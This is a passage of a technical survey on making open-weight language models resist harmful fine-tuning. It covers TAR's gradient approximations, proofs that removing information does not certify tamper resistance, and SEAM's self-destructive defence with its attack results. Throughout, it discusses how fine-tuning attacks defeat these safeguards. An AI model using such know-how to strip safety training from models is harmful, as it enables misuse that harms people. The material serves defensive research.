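The evidence for an unsuitable outer loss is the most direct, because Tamirisa and colleagues fixed the early recovery by changing the loss while keeping the first-order rule. A simple calculation suggests why. If the developer uses the negative of the attacker's loss as the outer loss, the outer gradient at each point of the attack is the attacker's gradient with the opposite sign. That gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds. In the one-weight model from earlier sections, it falls to 90% of its initial size after one step and to 35% after ten. TAR adds up the gradients from the whole attack,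 so the early points contribute the most.

Exact gradients would not correct this imbalance in the one-weight model, because they multiply each contribution by the inner-step Jacobians, which reduces it to 81% after one step and 12% after ten. An entropy loss avoids the problem because its gradient need not vanish when the attack succeeds. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test this explanation, and curvature changes in a real network but not in the one-weight model.

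There is also good evidence that the inner loop was too short. In the previous section's experiments on TAR and on image editing, longer simulated attacks improved resistance under the same gradient rule. But the benefit of extra steps may level off. In *BLADE* (2026), which applies bilevel optimisation to unlearning, three inner steps were consistently better than none, while six brought diminishing returns. TAR also resisted many attacks about eight times as long as those it had simulated, so the horizon is not a strict limit.

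A defence can work in its developers' tests and fail elsewhere because it was trained against a narrow range of simulated attackers. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested four methods for making image generators and classifiers resist harmful fine-tuning, and also ran experiments on language models. The tests changed the harmful data, the way of adapting the model, or the initialisation, one at a time. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the protected model relearned the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one. The paper concludes that the methods overfit to the attacker they were trained against. An exact gradient would not prevent this, because it would be exact only for the simulated attack.

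The case for gradient bias is mainly mathematical. The dropped term contains the effect of the released weights on the attacker's learning, and it grows with the length of the attack. But there is little experimental evidence that restoring it would help. The closest experiments are the failed attempts by Sondej and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, to shrink an attacker's gradients, which means reducing ‖∇L‖² directly in the expansion above. For example, they tried to silence the activations that feed into a layer and to adjust weights so that less of the gradient passed back through it.

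These results are only weak evidence that the dropped term is unimportant. Sondej and colleagues designed the edits by hand, whereas an exact hypergradient would show which changes slow a particular attack. They also tested the edits on a model with only 14 million weights, mostly one at a time and without a simulated attacker.

### Limits on what released weights can guarantee

Some of the difficulty may not depend on the training method. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that, contrary to a common idea, removing harmful information from a model instead of only hiding it is not enough to make the model resist fine-tuning. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent.

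The paper's simplest counterexample has one weight, a. The input x is 1 or −1, the correct label equals x, and the model outputs ax. At a = 0 the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the label. But the attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², so a single gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, where every answer is correct.

A second example shows that the information measure does not capture whether gradient descent can reduce the loss. Let the model output abx, with two weights a and b. It outputs zero at both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the two models have the same loss, ½, and contain the same information. From (0, 1), one gradient step of size 1 reaches (1, 1), where the loss is zero. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. In the expansion at the start of this section, the two models have the same L but different values of ‖∇L‖².

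Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee must constrain both the information in the released model and how an attack changes the weights during fine-tuning. It must also cover every attack the developer wants to rule out. In their earlier paper on convergence rates, they had proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences that slow training down, and that the work required grows only linearly with the size of the model.

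These proofs imply that even with a more accurate gradient, success against simulated attacks would not by itself guarantee success against real ones. A defence can still make attacks harder for less capable attackers or prevent accidental damage.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have trained the same fine-tuning-resistance objective with both exact and first-order gradients. Tamirisa and colleagues varied several parts of TAR, but not the gradient rule, and MLAC differs from TAR in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the rule's effect.

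*GIFT* (2025), a method for protecting image generators, compares a two-level update with simply adding the losses together. The two-level update takes a gradient step on safe images, then computes the gradient of a protective loss, which makes harmful concepts harder to learn. According to *GIFT*, this adds a second-order correction that keeps progress on the protective loss from making the safe loss harder to reduce. However, evaluating a gradient at shifted weights introduces a Hessian term even without differentiating through the step, as in first-order MAML, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that differentiation.

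The missing experiment now looks feasible. The replay method of Engstrom and colleagues could compute an exact gradient through TAR's 64-step attack by storing about 16 training states and running the attack three times. At two bytes per number, those states would take up about 770 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, or 96 GB for one with 1 billion. If a Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two gradients, each outer step would take as much as about 340 gradients, compared with 81 for TAR.

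A fair test of first-order and exact hypergradients would use the same losses, data and simulated attacks for both. It would also compare them at equal compute, because first-order training could use the computation it saves to simulate longer attacks. Even if exact hypergradients did no better, the first-order bias might still be harmful, because a loss that changes abruptly during an attack could make the exact hypergradient unhelpful too.

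### SEAM

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that uses second derivatives without simulating a long attack. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, so that an attacker who removes the safeguard is left with a useless model.

Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM minimises their cosine similarity

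c = g_h·g_b / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

An attack step of size α changes the loss on ordinary data by about −αc‖g_h‖‖g_b‖, where c is the cosine similarity between the harmful-data gradient g_h and the ordinary-data gradient g_b. If c is negative, the loss rises, so training on harmful data makes the model worse on ordinary data. SEAM reduces the inner product between these two gradients, whereas Reptile increases the inner product between gradients from the same task.

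Two other losses support this one. The first raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the rest of the training from ruining the model before any attack.

A stop-gradient on g_h and g_b would make the derivative of c zero. SEAM therefore needs second derivatives, and the exact expression is

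∇c = H_b v_b/‖g_b‖ + H_h v_h/‖g_h‖

where H_b and H_h are the Hessians of the two losses, v_b = g_h/‖g_h‖ − c g_b/‖g_b‖, and v_h is the same expression with the roles of h and b exchanged. SEAM estimates both products from differences between gradients:

H_b v_b ≈ [ g_b(θ + εv_b) − g_b(θ) ] / ε

and likewise for H_h v_h. This requires two extra gradient computations and no unrolling.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated ∇c is at most

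(ε/2)( C_h/‖g_h‖ + C_b/‖g_b‖ ) + O(ε²)

where C_h and C_b limit how fast the two Hessians change near θ. The error is zero if both losses are quadratic, and it shrinks in proportion to ε. The bound becomes weak when either gradient is very short. In their tests, an ε of 0.001 worked well, while values of 0.000001 and of 0.01 or more made the estimate inaccurate and either damaged the model before an attack or weakened the self-destructive effect.

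The bound covers only the error in computing ∇c. It does not limit what an attacker can achieve, because c describes the gradients at the released weights and can change as soon as fine-tuning begins.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested SEAM on the language model Llama-2-7B. SEAM lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. In their main comparison, attacks used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps at five levels of intensity. SEAM had the lowest final harmfulness of the defences tested, which included TAR. Under the strongest attack, the SEAM-treated model's general score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some tasks.

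In another experiment, SEAM trained on seven categories of harmful request, and the attacker used the other categories. Both scores are percentages.

| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, undefended | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Second level | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| Third level | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
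| Fourth level | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. By this standard, the weakest attack in the table succeeded, but only narrowly and with much less effect than on the undefended model. Stronger attacks failed because the model stopped giving harmful answers. From the third level up, its general abilities also declined sharply.

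Without the cosine loss, attacks left the model's general score largely unchanged, so this loss causes the self-destructive effect. Removing it is equivalent to putting a stop-gradient on both g_h and g_b. The experiment therefore shows that second derivatives are essential to SEAM, but not that they would improve TAR, whose first-order gradient still provides a training signal. The cosine loss also about tripled training time, although SEAM still trained faster than the slowest of the other defences.

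Wang and colleagues report that SEAM remained robust to several attacks adapted to it, including one that also trained on ordinary tasks. They leave open whether an attacker could optimise for a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, and they did not test very large models. TamperBench's attack search is a relevant test for a self-destructive model because it rejects configurations that reduce the model's abilities too much, but Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM with it. They did test SDD, another defence meant to make a model's answers worse after harmful fine-tuning. For both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness of the SDD-defended model after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's.
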